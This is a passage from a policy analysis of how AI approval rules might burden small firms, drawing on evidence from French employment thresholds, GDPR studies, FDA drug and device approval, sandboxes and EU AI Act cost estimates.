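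This is encouraging for anyone designing an AI rule, since exemptions seem to have more than offset the disadvantage of being small. But the study covers all regulation together, so it doesn't isolate the effect of one demanding rule that applies equally to everybody. It also leaves out the costs of setting up a compliance system, the investments that firms abandon because of regulatory risk, and fees to outside lawyers and consultants. In surveys, these fees made up only 2.8% of compliance costs in finance and 8.7% in manufacturing, but a 12-person company with no lawyer of its own might buy nearly all its help from outside.

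Shikhar Singla reaches a different answer. In figures quoted by the Center for Freedom and Prosperity, regulation costs small firms an average of $9,093 per employee and large firms $5,246. Doubling regulatory costs reduces employment at small firms by 1.5% and raises it at large ones by 1.4%. Singla must be counting much more than staff time, since 3.33% of a $60,000 salary is only about $2,000. Both studies can be right if small firms spend little on compliance staff but lose a lot in other ways. Under an approval rule, most of the burden may come from waiting, so payroll figures alone could understate the effect on small firms.

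### Staying below the threshold

An exemption protects a small firm until the firm outgrows it. French companies take on extra duties when they reach 50 employees, including a health and safety committee and a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of payroll. Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, studied how these duties affected patenting at 182,347 firms between 1994 and 2007.

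Larger firms were generally more likely to hold a patent, but the share with one dipped among firms with just under 50 employees. Those firms might have differed in other ways, so Aghion and colleagues also studied what happened when demand for a firm's exports grew for reasons outside its control. Among 20,640 manufacturers, a 10% larger market led to about 1.1% more patents two years later. Firms with 45 to 49 employees increased their patenting much less. They seem to have passed up chances to grow because reaching 50 employees would have brought extra duties.

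Patenting also rose with firm size only about 94.9% as steeply above the threshold as below it. In the model Aghion and colleagues used, that ratio equals (1 − t)², where t is the tax on profits that would have the same effect as the regulation. This gives a tax of about 2.6%, although other ways of estimating the slopes give 1% to 5%.

Even a small tax can be a strong reason not to grow if a firm that crosses a threshold owes it on all its profit. Suppose a firm makes $10 million a year in profit, and a new product would add $1 million but push the firm over the threshold. A 2.6% tax on the full $11 million would be $286,000, more than a quarter of the gain.

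Aghion and colleagues estimate that the French rules reduced innovation across the economy by 5.7%, enough to lower annual growth from about 1.7% to 1.6%. That figure depends heavily on their model, which extends results from firms of roughly 10 to 100 employees to the whole economy. The loss was confined to incremental patents, perhaps because a firm that is going to grow past the size threshold anyway has a reason to attempt a more radical invention.

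An AI developer with $490 million in revenue could face the same choice under a $500 million exemption. If a new product added $20 million in annual sales and pushed the company over the threshold, compliance at $5 million a year would take a quarter of those sales. A startup with $2 million in sales has little reason to care yet, and in the French model firms far below the threshold innovate as if the rule didn't exist. A high threshold moves the problem from startups to a few much larger companies.

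The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Public Interest Comment on Laws and Regulations That Raise Barriers to Competition* recommends that agencies withdraw small-business relief more gradually as firms grow. That would be easy enough with fees and reporting but harder with launch approval, which a developer either needs or doesn't. A regulator could still start with a short screening test and require fuller examinations as the company grew.

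### Could AI do the paperwork?

O'Keefe and Frazier, who generally place themselves on opposite sides of the debate over AI regulation, think AI could make compliance much cheaper. In a paper published by the Institute for Law & AI in January 2026, they suggest that AI agents could test models for dangerous abilities, watch for security incidents, write the required reports and answer regulators' questions. Large firms could use the same agents, but small firms would gain more relative to their size because the fixed cost of compliance is a bigger share of their budget.

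The argument depends on the tools being available before the rule takes effect. To guarantee this, O'Keefe and Frazier propose an "automatability trigger", a clause that keeps a law from taking effect until compliance is cheap. In their example, the law would restrict the export of models that make it much easier to engineer a pathogen. It would take effect one month after the Commerce Secretary found that an automated test could identify such models with false positive and false negative rates of no more than 1% each. The test would also have to be available to every covered firm on fair terms, for no more than $10,000 per model.

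They accept that the dangerous models might be built before the test is ready, in which case the law would start too late. Someone could also misuse the test by training a model to score highly on it, producing the ability that the law was meant to contain.

Some compliance work also can't be automated. An AI agent can't guard a data centre, and some safety tests need people by design. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (Marino and Lane, 2026) describes another obstacle that would affect small firms in particular. A company that builds on other people's models and data may have to prove facts about them that it can't inspect, and verifying such information remotely and reliably was still an open research problem. If only one or two vendors sold approved compliance tools, they could also charge enough to cancel much of the saving from automation.

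Even if all these assumptions hold, automation does little about the wait. If the 12-person company's application cost $10,000 instead of $250,000, its total bill would fall from $1.45 million to $1.21 million, which is still 17% of its cash. O'Keefe and Frazier say that AI can't remove the cost of a delay that the law sets in advance, such as a six-month ban on releasing a model's weights.

But regulators might be able to shorten a wait caused by a backlog. O'Keefe and Frazier suggest that regulators could use AI too, for instance to answer companies' requests for guidance almost immediately. If similar tools cut the review from 90 days to 30, the 12-person company would save $800,000, more than three times what it would save if the application were free.

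## What did Europe's data-protection law do to startups?

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the best-measured case of a broad technology rule, and it has no revenue threshold that exempts startups. Since 25 May 2018, it has required firms that handle EU residents' personal data to have a legal ground for doing so, such as consent, to protect the data, and to let people see, correct or erase it. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is larger. Unlike an approval system, the GDPR lets firms launch products without permission, and regulators step in afterwards, if at all.

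Economists have looked for the law's effects in venture deals, app stores, websites and company accounts. Garrett Johnson reviewed their work and found that most, but not all, of it documented harm to firms. Several of the main figures changed as the papers were revised, and some of the older ones are still cited.

### Venture deals

Economists can measure the law's effect by comparing the change in Europe with the change somewhere else over the same period, a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose European startups close 100 venture deals a month before the law and 90 after it, while American startups go from 100 to 110. A simple before-and-after comparison gives a loss of 10 deals a month in Europe, but difference-in-differences gives a loss of 20, on the assumption that Europe would otherwise have kept pace with the United States and reached 110.

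Within months of the law's rollout, Jia, Jin and Wagman (2018) compared European and American startups in *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment*, using deals from July 2017 to September 2018. After the rollout, European startups closed 17.6% fewer deals a week and raised 39.6% less in an average deal, relative to American startups. The version published in 2021, which covers January 2014 to April 2019, found a 26.1% fall in monthly deals, according to INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021), a summary from the journal's publisher. The fall was about 30% for startups up to three years old, 31% for those that depend heavily on data, and 34% for early-stage deals.

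The youngest startups may not have done much worse than the rest. *Data Regulation and Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2021) reports that first-round deals, the ones that get a company started, fell by only 17.8%. This figure and the earlier one may come from slightly different calculations, but the gap is a reason not to rely heavily on the earlier one. First-round deals fell more for startups that sell to consumers (22.7%) than for those that sell to businesses (12.4%), and a firm selling security software to banks looks more like the second group.

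Using the United States as the comparison could make the study's estimate of the damage in Europe too low or too high. American startups with European users must also obey the GDPR, so the law may have reduced their deals too, which would make the estimate too low. But investors who avoid Europe may put their money into American startups instead, which would make it too high. If five of the ten extra American deals in the example had moved from Europe, Europe would have reached only 105 without the law, and the true loss would be 15, not 20.

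Different trends in Europe and America could also distort the comparison. Jia and colleagues saw no noticeable difference between the two trends before the EU adopted the law in 2016, and they got a similar result when they compared Europe with the rest of the world. An American boom is therefore an unlikely explanation. But the method can't distinguish the law's effect from a European slump that happened to begin in mid-2018.

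A follow-up study, *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and colleagues, 2025), deals with this problem better. It found that European deals led by American investors fell by 20.6% and those led by European investors fell by 13.0%, though the second estimate is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025) have since rebuilt the analysis as a triple difference, which also compares data-heavy industries with other industries on each side of the Atlantic. A general European slump would hit both kinds of industry and cancel out. On this test, funding rounds with American investors and no European ones still fell by 19.2% in the data-heavy industries. Some of the missing rounds may have gained a European partner, since the earlier version found that joint deals became about 37% more likely.

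### The missing apps

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. The number of apps leaving the store rose from about 100,000 a quarter to 600,000 in the quarter when the law took effect, and about a third of all apps disappeared. The number of new apps fell by 47.2%.

This study has no proper comparison group. In the year after the GDPR took effect, 42.1% of apps by EU developers left the store, compared with 37.7% to 50% of apps by developers in Israel, India, Japan, Korea, Russia and Taiwan, depending on the country. The GDPR may have caused apps to leave worldwide, since the store sells everywhere, or something else at the time may have caused them to leave.

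Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) think Google, rather than the law, caused the drop in apps in its store. Google announced in December 2017 that apps would have to meet a minimum technical standard, then carried out what the researchers describe as the first large removal of old apps in the store's ten years. The number of apps began to fall in late March 2018, eight weeks before the law took effect, with 116,654 disappearing in a single day. Apple's store saw no similar collapse. The researchers add that many of the missing apps may have been copies of popular ones with advertising trackers added, whose removal would be no loss.

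Janßen and colleagues have some evidence that privacy rules mattered. Among apps that asked for sensitive permissions, such as access to a user's contacts, 29.7% left within a quarter, compared with 15.6% of other apps. But Google was also removing apps that collected personal data without a privacy policy, which could produce the same pattern. The apps that left had only about 3.3% of total usage, so "a third of apps" is a poor measure of what users lost.

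The fall in new apps is harder to dismiss, because removing old apps doesn't reduce the number of new ones. Stricter screening by Google could reduce it, but the number of new apps also halved in Apple's store. In both stores the decline started before the law took effect in May 2018, which may be because developers were anticipating the law or because the app market was maturing.

The number of new apps that reached 10,000 installations fell by 43.7%, almost as much as the number of new apps overall, and usage of each new cohort fell by 45.3% relative to the size of the market. So whatever cut the number of new apps seems to have removed good and bad ones at nearly the same rate. If developers could have told in advance which apps would succeed, they would have abandoned the weak ones and users would have lost little. The same could happen with defensive tools, if nobody can predict which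 small companies will build the important ones.

Janßen and colleagues also surveyed 650 German app developers in October 2019. One in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. The survey is more direct evidence than the store data, though it leaves out developers who had quit, and it suggests smaller losses than the store data do.

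### Why websites dropped small suppliers

Most websites rely on outside companies to sell their advertising, host their videos and count their visitors. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, tracked which of these suppliers more than 27,000 sites used through 2018, visiting each site as if from France. One week after the law took effect, sites used 15% fewer suppliers. They were more likely to keep the big ones, especially those owned by Google and Facebook, and market concentration rose 17%.

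A small supplier could lose business this way even if it followed the rules. A website might be fined if its supplier broke them, so a well-known supplier seemed safer, or it might have had a better product. Concentration rose whether or not a site asked for consent, so visitors' consent choices don't explain the increase.

By the end of the year both measures had returned to their earlier levels, except in advertising, the category regulators watched most closely. Sites still used 6% fewer advertising suppliers, and concentration in that category was still 6.3% higher. The recovery may have been less complete than it looks, because websites had been adding suppliers for over a decade and might have added more without the law. Regulators also barely enforced the rules during the recovery. They issued no fines in this industry until the end of 2020, and many sites kept loading trackers before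 they had consent.

### Profits

Frey and Presidente (2024) find that the GDPR had no significant effect across all industries. Profits fell by 2.1% at the technology firms most exposed to European consumers, and sales didn't change. These results replace the most quoted figures on profits, which come from an earlier version of the paper, *Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance* (Chen, Frey and Presidente, 2022). That version reported that the GDPR cut the profits of exposed firms by 8% and their sales by 2%, with small technology companies losing almost twice the average.

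Both versions use a form of difference-in-differences that compares firms by their degree of exposure to the law, measured by the share of output that their industry in their country sells in Europe. Firms with more exposure should lose more after 2018. The 2022 version counted all sales to Europe. The 2024 version counts only sales to consumers, whose data the law protects, and adjusts for changes in the European economy that could have hurt the same firms. It also leaves European companies out of the main analysis, because the effects of other European events could be confused with those of the law. The newer estimate is more believable, but it comes from 276,638 patent-holding firms outside the EU, which are very different from a new startup in Berlin.

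One-off expenses and wage costs rose, but ordinary operating costs did not, and the loss of profit was no longer detectable from 2019. This suggests that compliance was more a setup cost than a permanent one.

Whether small firms lost more than large ones depends on how Frey and Presidente measure size. They find no difference when they sort firms by sales. When they sort by number of employees, small firms lost about two percentage points more. When they sort by total assets, only small firms had a statistically significant loss. Frey and Presidente conclude that the burden fell mainly on smaller companies, but they warn that their database has too few small firms to suit the question well, and they don't insist that the GDPR caused the losses.

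### Was it the rules or the uncertainty?

Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen (2026) read this research differently in a Brookings Institution article, *Regulatory uncertainty is what actually holds back innovation*. They accept that the GDPR probably did some harm, and they cite the 8% and 2% figures. But they argue that uncertainty about what the rules are, or how regulators will apply them, disrupts innovation far more than regulation itself. A firm that can't easily reverse an investment may sensibly wait until the rules are clear.

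They note that after the GDPR some firms moved from radically new products to small improvements, and suggest that doubts about how to comply may explain part of the shift. If so, regulation does not generally cause such a shift. The French rules for firms with 50 or more employees reduced only incremental patents, and those rules were clear enough for firms to stop growing just short of 50 employees.

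Investors' behaviour fits the uncertainty argument well. A European startup faces the same law whoever funds it, yet Jia and colleagues found that deals with foreign investors fell by 22.2% and deals with domestic investors by 12.1%. Domestic investors probably had a better idea of how their national regulator would behave. Jia and colleagues point out that they may also have had fewer good alternatives, so uncertainty may not explain the whole gap.

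The timing fits less well. Doubt about the law should have been greatest between its adoption in April 2016 and its rollout two years later. Yet *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation*, the published version of the venture study, finds considerably smaller effects in those two years than after the rollout. However, deals for consumer-facing startups had already fallen before the rollout. Big platforms such as Google and Facebook also didn't explain how they would comply until around May 2018, so the small firms that depended on them were uncertain until the last moment.

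In the German survey, more developers mentioned administrative burdens (85%) and extra costs (48%) than a lack of knowledge about the law's details (36%). Among developers who relied on advertising, 38% said their revenue had fallen. Clearer guidance would have helped developers who didn't know the law's details, but it wouldn't have restored advertising revenue that the law was partly designed to restrict.

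The recoveries in profits and in the use of website suppliers could fit either explanation, uncertainty or the cost of the rules. Firms may have come to understand the rules, finished paying for new systems, or noticed that the rules weren't being enforced. The GDPR studies therefore support a weaker claim than the Brookings one. Uncertainty did some of the damage, probably most of all among distant investors, but none of these studies separates its effect from the cost of the rules well enough to show which was larger.

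### What carries over to approval rules

The GDPR hurt small and young firms more than large ones, and this is the finding most likely to apply to AI. The causes would remain under an approval rule: compliance costs that don't shrink with the firm, investors who avoid what they can't assess, and customers who choose the supplier that looks safest. The last of these could be stronger than under the GDPR, because a bank comparing a large vendor's approved product with a startup's product still in review wouldn't have to guess which was safer to buy.

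The difference between large and small firms was modest, though, and the law covers firms of every size. The finding is therefore a fair guide to an approval rule that applies regardless of revenue or spending. If a rule exempts startups with low revenue or spending, their nearest equivalent in these studies is the small firms that had to wait for Google and Facebook to announce their plans.

The size of the GDPR losses isn't a reliable forecast of what AI approval rules would do. The GDPR reaches almost any company with customer records and limits what many of them sell, whereas an approval rule for frontier models would directly cover only a handful of developers. But firms that were slow to comply with the GDPR could keep trading for years, while a firm waiting for approval can't sell its new product. A forecast of a 26% fall in venture deals could therefore be much too high for AI startups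 in general and much too low for a startup whose only product is awaiting approval.

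## What have product-approval systems done to small innovators?

A drug company can't sell a new medicine in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. China already makes some AI services register before launch, but drug approval has a much longer record, and economists have studied its effects since the 1970s. Most of their evidence suggests that approval is harder on small firms than on large ones, but also that compulsory testing can be worth the delay when buyers can't judge a product for themselves.

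### How the FDA decides

A company with a new drug tests it on animals, then sends the FDA the results and a plan for human trials. It can start the trials 30 days later unless the FDA objects. Trials usually run in three phases, growing from a few dozen people to hundreds or thousands. The company then applies for approval. The FDA aims to decide within ten months of accepting the application for review, or six months if the drug could significantly improve on existing treatments.

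Medical devices fall into three classes. Makers of low-risk devices (Class I) generally only have to register. Makers of moderate-risk devices (Class II) usually have to show that their device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. High-risk devices (Class III), such as stents that hold arteries open, generally need clinical evidence that they are safe and effective.

*Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) puts the average cost of meeting FDA requirements at $24 million for a Class II device and $75 million for a Class III device. The figures come from *FDA Impact on U.S. Medical Technology Innovation* (2010), a survey of 204 mostly young companies. The companies also said that a high-risk device took 54 months from their first contact with the FDA to approval, compared with 11 months in Europe. These are the companies' own estimates, and they include time spent on trials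 as well as waiting for the FDA.

### New drugs after 1962

Until 1962, the FDA had at most 180 days to block a new drug as unsafe, and if it did nothing, the company could start selling. Congress then removed the deadline and barred companies from selling a new drug until the FDA approved it. It also required them to prove that the drug worked, as well as that it was safe.

The number of new drugs then fell from an average of 41.5 a year in 1951–62 to 16.1 a year in 1963–70. To find out how much of the fall the law had caused, Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, estimated how many drugs companies would have introduced without it, using this model:

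new drugs in a year = k × (drugs companies want on the market − drugs already there)

In Peltzman's model, the number of new drugs that companies want to introduce depends on how many prescriptions pharmacies fill and how much people spend on doctors. Data from 1948 to 1962 suggested that companies closed about two-thirds of the gap between the number they wanted and the number they introduced each year. The model predicted about 41 new drugs a year after 1962, but companies introduced only about 16. Peltzman therefore attributed the whole fall to the 1962 law, and estimated that the loss to patients was equivalent to a 5% to 10% tax on all their drug purchases.

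That is a lot to conclude from 15 years of data, especially as the number of new drugs had already dropped from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the law passed. In the model, changes in market size account for the earlier drop, but a formula that fits 15 years well can still fail in the next eight. A comparison with Britain gives a similar result. American companies introduced 1.13 new drugs for every British one in 1960–61 but only 0.52 in 1966–71, a fall of 54%, compared with the 61% shortfall that the model implies.

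The FDA's commissioner instead attributed the decline in new drugs to scientists having temporarily used up the easy discoveries, since new drugs had also become rarer in Britain, France and West Germany. He also argued that the missing American drugs were mostly minor ones. Grabowski, in *Drug Regulation and Innovation*, replies that those countries had tightened their own rules in the early 1960s, and that American rules also discouraged foreign companies that hoped to sell in the United States. The FDA's count of important drugs was unreliable. In four assessments between 1971 and 1974, it found from 4 to 21 important advances among the drugs introduced in 1959. Grabowski concludes that regulation was one of the main causes of the decline.

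Even if the law caused most of the decline, the tax estimate is incomplete because Peltzman left drug safety out of the calculation. The study also can't separate the effect of losing the 180-day deadline from the effect of having to prove that a drug works. An AI law could require approval but not anything as expensive as a large clinical trial.

Peltzman also found that companies concentrated their important new drugs in larger markets after 1962, a finding that may matter more for defensive tools. The average category that received an important new drug accounted for 1.82% of all prescriptions before the law and 3.49% after it. Fixed costs would be expected to have this effect, since a company needs more customers to recover them. A tool that protects one neglected piece of industrial software could become unprofitable in the same way, even if it worked very well.

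### Which firms lost

Thomas (1990), in *Regulation and Firm Size*, compared American drug companies with British ones to separate the effect of FDA rules from worldwide trends. American companies with smaller research budgets suffered "devastating" reductions in research productivity. The largest companies had moderate declines and seem to have gained overall, because they had fewer competitors and sold more. Salop and Scheffman (1983) had already described how a company can gain when its rivals' costs rise. Because Britain also tightened its rules in the 1960s, the comparison probably understates the effect of regulation.

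It is less clear whether the FDA also reviews large companies' drugs faster. According to the scoping review *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, one researcher found faster reviews for larger companies and those that had previously submitted more drugs. That advantage shrank after a 1992 law let the FDA charge companies fees, which paid for more reviewers. Other researchers found that a company's characteristics made little or no difference. A small firm may therefore suffer mainly from the cost of trials, which it has to pay even if the FDA waives the application fee, now more than $4 million, for its first drug.

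Being first can also be a disadvantage. Stern (2017), in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, found that the first high-risk device of its kind spent 34%, or 7.2 months, longer in review than the devices that followed it. Those figures imply review times of about 28 months for the first device and 21 for later ones. The devices in the study dated from 1977 to 2007, according to OrthoStreams' *What's the Real Reason for FDA Device Delays?* (2015).

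Many of the longest delays involved devices that used technology the FDA already knew but fell into a new product category, so unfamiliar technology wasn't the main reason for the delays. Waits became shorter once the FDA published objective guidelines for a category. In effect, the first company waits while the regulator works out what to test, and its competitors benefit.

Small companies were less likely to make the first device of a new kind. Fierce Biotech's *Study*, a news report on an earlier draft of the research, says that private companies with revenue below $500 million made 14% of follow-on devices but 7% of new ones. It puts the cost of the extra delay at $6.7 million, on top of an average of $94 million to bring a high-risk device to market. That 7% increase in cost seems too small to explain the whole gap, and small companies might have avoided unproven markets anyway. There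 is more solid support for publishing guidelines early, and an AI regulator that published its tests before the first application would help whoever had to go first.

### What happened when the FDA relaxed its rules

Most of this evidence comes from comparing countries or periods that differ in many ways. Rogers instead compares device types that the FDA moved to a lower class with similar types that it left alone. The FDA moved 12 types, including daily-wear soft contact lenses, from Class III to Class II on its own initiative. Patents and device submissions for those types then rose by 140% to 337%, depending on the comparison group.

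The number of companies submitting their first device rose by 600%, but from a small base. For each type of device, there were about seven newcomers a decade instead of one. The comparison by experience is more informative, as submissions rose by about 850% among companies with the least experience of FDA reviews and about 50% among those with the most. Patenting also rose most at the smallest companies.

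Moving devices from Class II to Class I had smaller effects. The number of new companies filing patents rose by 72%. The total number of patents rose by 62%, though this increase isn't statistically significant in Rogers's preferred comparison. The prices of medical procedures using the devices fell by 32%.

Safety didn't clearly change when devices moved from Class III to Class II, though hospitalisations may have risen. After the move from Class II to Class I, reported hospitalisations fell by 61% to 71%. Rogers's explanation is that companies accused of selling a faulty device could no longer defend themselves in court by pointing to its FDA clearance. Without that defence, large companies invested more in safety. Small companies responded less, probably because they could go bankrupt before paying the full damages. Leaving AI to product liability, as David Sacks prefers, might therefore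 do less to improve safety at startups than at large developers. Rogers suggests making small companies carry insurance, so that insurers have a reason to check their safety.

The safety result may partly reflect changes in reporting. Matthew Fiedler, in *Comments on “Regulating the Innovators”*, notes that the FDA's database of injuries and deaths began to include more kinds of report during the 1990s, adding manufacturers' reports in 1996, around the time that many devices moved to Class I. If the change affected some types of device more than others, the comparison could be misleading. Rogers replies that the rules on reporting serious injuries are strictly enforced, and that a later round of deregulation in 2015, when companies had no such legal defence to lose, produced no similar fall. That makes a reporting error less likely but doesn't rule it out.

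Fiedler also doubts that the results apply to other Class III devices, because the FDA chose to downgrade devices it already considered safer. Rogers estimates that moving a device type from Class III to Class II stops making it less safe once it has been on the market for about 30 years, and that the figure for a move from Class II to Class I is 63 years. No frontier model has been on the market for nearly that long. These results support lighter rules for familiar products, such as routine updates to a spam filter, much better than for a new model whose abilities nobody has measured.

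### What testing gives back

The clearest argument for approval is that it can keep harmful products off the market, as the FDA did in the United States with thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects in Europe. The FDA blocked it under the pre-1962 law, with the 180-day deadline still in place, so the case is better evidence for a safety veto than for what Congress added in 1962.

Testing can also help companies sell good products. In *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, Grennan and Town (2015) studied coronary stents between 2004 and 2013, when Europe required much less evidence than the United States. European doctors could choose from 39 stents on average and American doctors from 11. Stents that reached the American market arrived 10 months after their European launch. The gap in the industry survey was much longer, at 43 months, but the survey covered all kinds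 of high-risk devices and measured the time differently.

But European doctors knew less about what they were using. Only 20% of the stents sold only in Europe had a published clinical trial, compared with 85% of FDA-approved stents, whose trials were 4.7 times as large. While a stent was in American trials, European hospitals' use of it grew and became steadier. Use of stents outside those trials did not follow this pattern. Grennan and Town conclude that the trials gave doctors information they valued and couldn't get from ordinary use.

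They estimate that Europe would have gained 5% to 8% in total benefit to patients, hospitals and manufacturers if it had required at least six more months of testing. American policy was statistically indistinguishable from the best one in their model. Better monitoring after launch could have raised the total by up to 19% if it had been free and as informative as a trial.

Companies could have run these trials in Europe voluntarily, but most didn't. That is a good argument for compulsory tests when buyers can't judge quality themselves, as hospitals choosing security products usually can't. A startup with an excellent product might gain more from a trusted test than a famous vendor would. But 81% of the stents on sale in Europe never reached the United States. Those stents made up only 23% of European use, so doctors lost less than the 81% figure suggests, though that wouldn't help a small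 company that made one of them.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) claims more broadly that clear rules attract investment and that environmental standards "created Tesla and BYD". But emissions standards create demand for cleaner cars, and a licence to release an AI model wouldn't do the same for defensive tools. The GDPR studies also found less venture investment under a new rule. The stent evidence is a better reason to expect some benefit from approval, because it measures what buyers did when they got more information.

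### Where the comparison with medicine fails

In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell define approval regulation as a minimum set of experiments combined with a government licence that depends at least partly on the results. A regulator could apply this to AI by refusing to license a model until someone had tested whether it could help build a bioweapon. But they think that simply copying the FDA would work poorly for frontier AI.

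An AI product is harder to define than a drug, which is a fixed chemical for a stated use. A developer can retrain a model after approval, and a customer can connect it to new tools. The possible harms are also harder to estimate. A clinical trial can measure how often a drug damages the liver, but nobody can list everything that people will do with a general-purpose model. A bad drug mostly hurts the people who take it, but a hacker can use a model to hurt people who have never used it. The company that trains a model, the startup that adapts it and the business that uses it also share responsibility. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that regulators learn from other kinds of AI rules and from better tests.

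Frequent updates make the mismatch worse. If a startup improves its deepfake detector every month and each version needs a 90-day review, three versions are always waiting and customers have one that is three months out of date. If forgers switch to a new voice generator on 1 March and the startup updates its detector to catch it by 1 April, customers get the update at the end of June.

The FDA has a partial solution for medical devices that use AI. A company can submit a plan that describes the changes it expects to make and how it will test them. If the FDA approves the plan, the company can make those changes without applying again. The same approach could let a company update a detector to recognise new forgeries, while still requiring review if the company turned it into something else. It would work less well for a frontier model, because the developer may not know what the next version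 will be able to do.

Delay also does more harm when a product becomes outdated quickly. *The European Medical Device Ecosystem* models device makers whose patents lose part of their useful life to slow reviews. In the model, giving high-risk devices three more years of protection would raise companies' effort to develop devices for Europe by about 13%. Extra patent years would do little for an AI startup whose model is out of date within a year, so a regulator couldn't easily compensate it for a slow review.

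The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, opposes FDA-style approval for AI but considers the White House's informal reviews worse in some ways. An FDA-style agency has to decide on technical grounds tied to specific risks. Congress defines its powers, and companies can appeal its decisions. Those safeguards would help a startup more than a company whose chief executive can negotiate with the White House.

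### Regulatory sandboxes

A regulatory sandbox lets selected companies try a new product on real customers for a limited time, under supervision and often with lighter rules. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority opened the first one for financial technology in 2016. In *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding*, Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2024) found that companies raised about 15% more capital after entering the sandbox. Their chance of raising any capital rose by 50%, and they were more likely to survive and to file patents.

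However, the regulator chose which companies to let in, looking for genuine innovation and a benefit to consumers. In the first year it received 146 applications and accepted 50, and 41 companies went on to testing. Investors might have backed those companies anyway. Companies entered in successive groups, so Cornelli and colleagues reduce this problem by comparing those already inside with those that had not yet entered. But a company might apply just as it prepares to raise money, in which case some of the increase would have come without the sandbox. Investors may also have moved money from companies outside the sandbox to those inside, leaving the industry as a whole no better funded.

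Even if the 15% is entirely real, it wouldn't cover a long wait. The 12-person security company that hoped to raise $5 million would get another $750,000, but it would spend $1.2 million on running costs during a 90-day review. A sandbox would help such a company much more by letting it sell to a few customers during the review.

### Fast lanes for emergencies

Since 2004, the FDA has been able to authorise an unapproved drug or vaccine in a declared emergency. The evidence must suggest that the product may be effective and that its benefits outweigh its risks, and there must be no adequate approved alternative. This is a lower standard than full approval requires.

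Moderna had about 830 employees and had never sold a product when the Covid-19 pandemic began. It started its main vaccine trial on 27 July 2020, applied for emergency authorisation on 30 November and received it 18 days later. The later review for full approval took about five months. A small, inexperienced company can therefore win emergency authorisation quickly. But the American government had committed almost $1 billion to developing the vaccine, including a trial with 30,000 volunteers, and few startups could pay for that themselves.

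Novavax, another company that had never brought a product to market, applied for emergency authorization on 31 January 2022 and waited 163 days. It had struggled with manufacturing, and by then Americans already had other vaccines, so there was less urgency. Emergency authorization was open to both companies, but it was much faster for the one that applied when the need was greatest.

Researchers can't deliberately infect people with smallpox to see whether a treatment works. In such cases the FDA's Animal Rule, which dates from 2002, lets the agency accept evidence of effectiveness from animals, along with safety tests in people. The rule made it possible for SIGA Technologies, a company with a few dozen employees, to get its smallpox drug approved after testing its safety in 359 healthy volunteers. The FDA approved the drug in July 2018, about seven months after the application. Development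 still took more than a decade, and SIGA survived it largely because the government funded the work and bought two million courses for its stockpile before approval.

An AI regulator could borrow the idea by accepting tests on a simulated computer network, since developers should not attack a real hospital to test a defence. It could also give a narrow product, such as a deepfake detector, a quick review with a firm deadline, because attackers would gain little from such a product.

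A fast lane is harder to justify for a model that finds software flaws, because releasing it early to everyone would help attackers too. But emergency authorisation comes with conditions, and the FDA can withdraw it. The agency authorised hydroxychloroquine for Covid-19 in March 2020 and revoked the authorisation eleven weeks later, after further evidence weighed against the drug. A regulator could similarly let vetted defenders use a new model through an API during the review, with their activity logged, and cut off anyone who misused it. This wouldn't work for an open-weight model, because nobody can recall the copies.

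Giving more small firms access would also increase the risk of misuse. If each firm independently had a 0.1% chance of letting an attacker use its account during the review, the chance of at least one such breach would be about 2% with 20 firms and 63% with 1,000. These odds are only illustrative, and a stolen account does less damage than stolen weights because the developer can close the account. But a regulator would still have a reason to prefer a few large companies. Small firms would have a better chance of getting access if they could use the model on the developer's own secure computers, because they wouldn't each have to build the same protection.

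## What do we know about AI rules and startups so far?

Privacy law and drug approval are only stand-ins for AI regulation. There is much less direct evidence about AI rules, because most are new and some don't apply yet. One statistical study compares the number of AI companies founded in Europe and America, but its data end before Europe's AI Act imposed any duties. Most other numbers in the debate come from cost estimates, economic forecasts and surveys that trade groups paid for. China comes closest to a real test of approval because it makes companies register AI services before launch, but its regulator publishes little about how long companies wait.

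### The 17% figure

Critics of the AI Act have said it adds 17% to the cost of AI. The number comes from *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, which the think tank CEPS and two consultancies prepared for the European Commission in late 2020. They assumed an AI product that cost €170,000 to develop and estimated the cost of meeting five requirements then under discussion.

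| Requirement | Estimated cost | Who would pay it, in the Commission's view |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | €2,763 | The supplier |
| Documents and records | €4,390 | The supplier |
| Information for users | €3,627 | The supplier |
| Human oversight | €7,764 | The business using the system |
| Robustness and accuracy | €10,733 | Only suppliers that don't already test their products properly |
| Total | €29,277 (17% of €170,000) | |

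The European Commission's impact assessment counted only the first three rows for a supplier that follows normal business practice. It then subtracted about a third for work the supplier would have done anyway, which left €6,000 to €7,000 per system. The Commission called this roughly 4–5% of the development cost, although it works out to 3.5% to 4.1%.

*How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (Mueller, 2021), a report from the Center for Data Innovation, applied the 17% overhead to all AI spending and estimated that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years. In September 2021, Laurer, Renda and Yeung, who had worked on the original study, published a correction in CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act*. They pointed out that the main requirements apply only to "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, which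 they had assumed to be 10% of all AI systems, and that the full 17% applies only to a company that doesn't already meet any of the requirements. The Commission estimated the cost for high-risk systems at €100 million to €500 million in 2025, plus about €100 million for outside checks.

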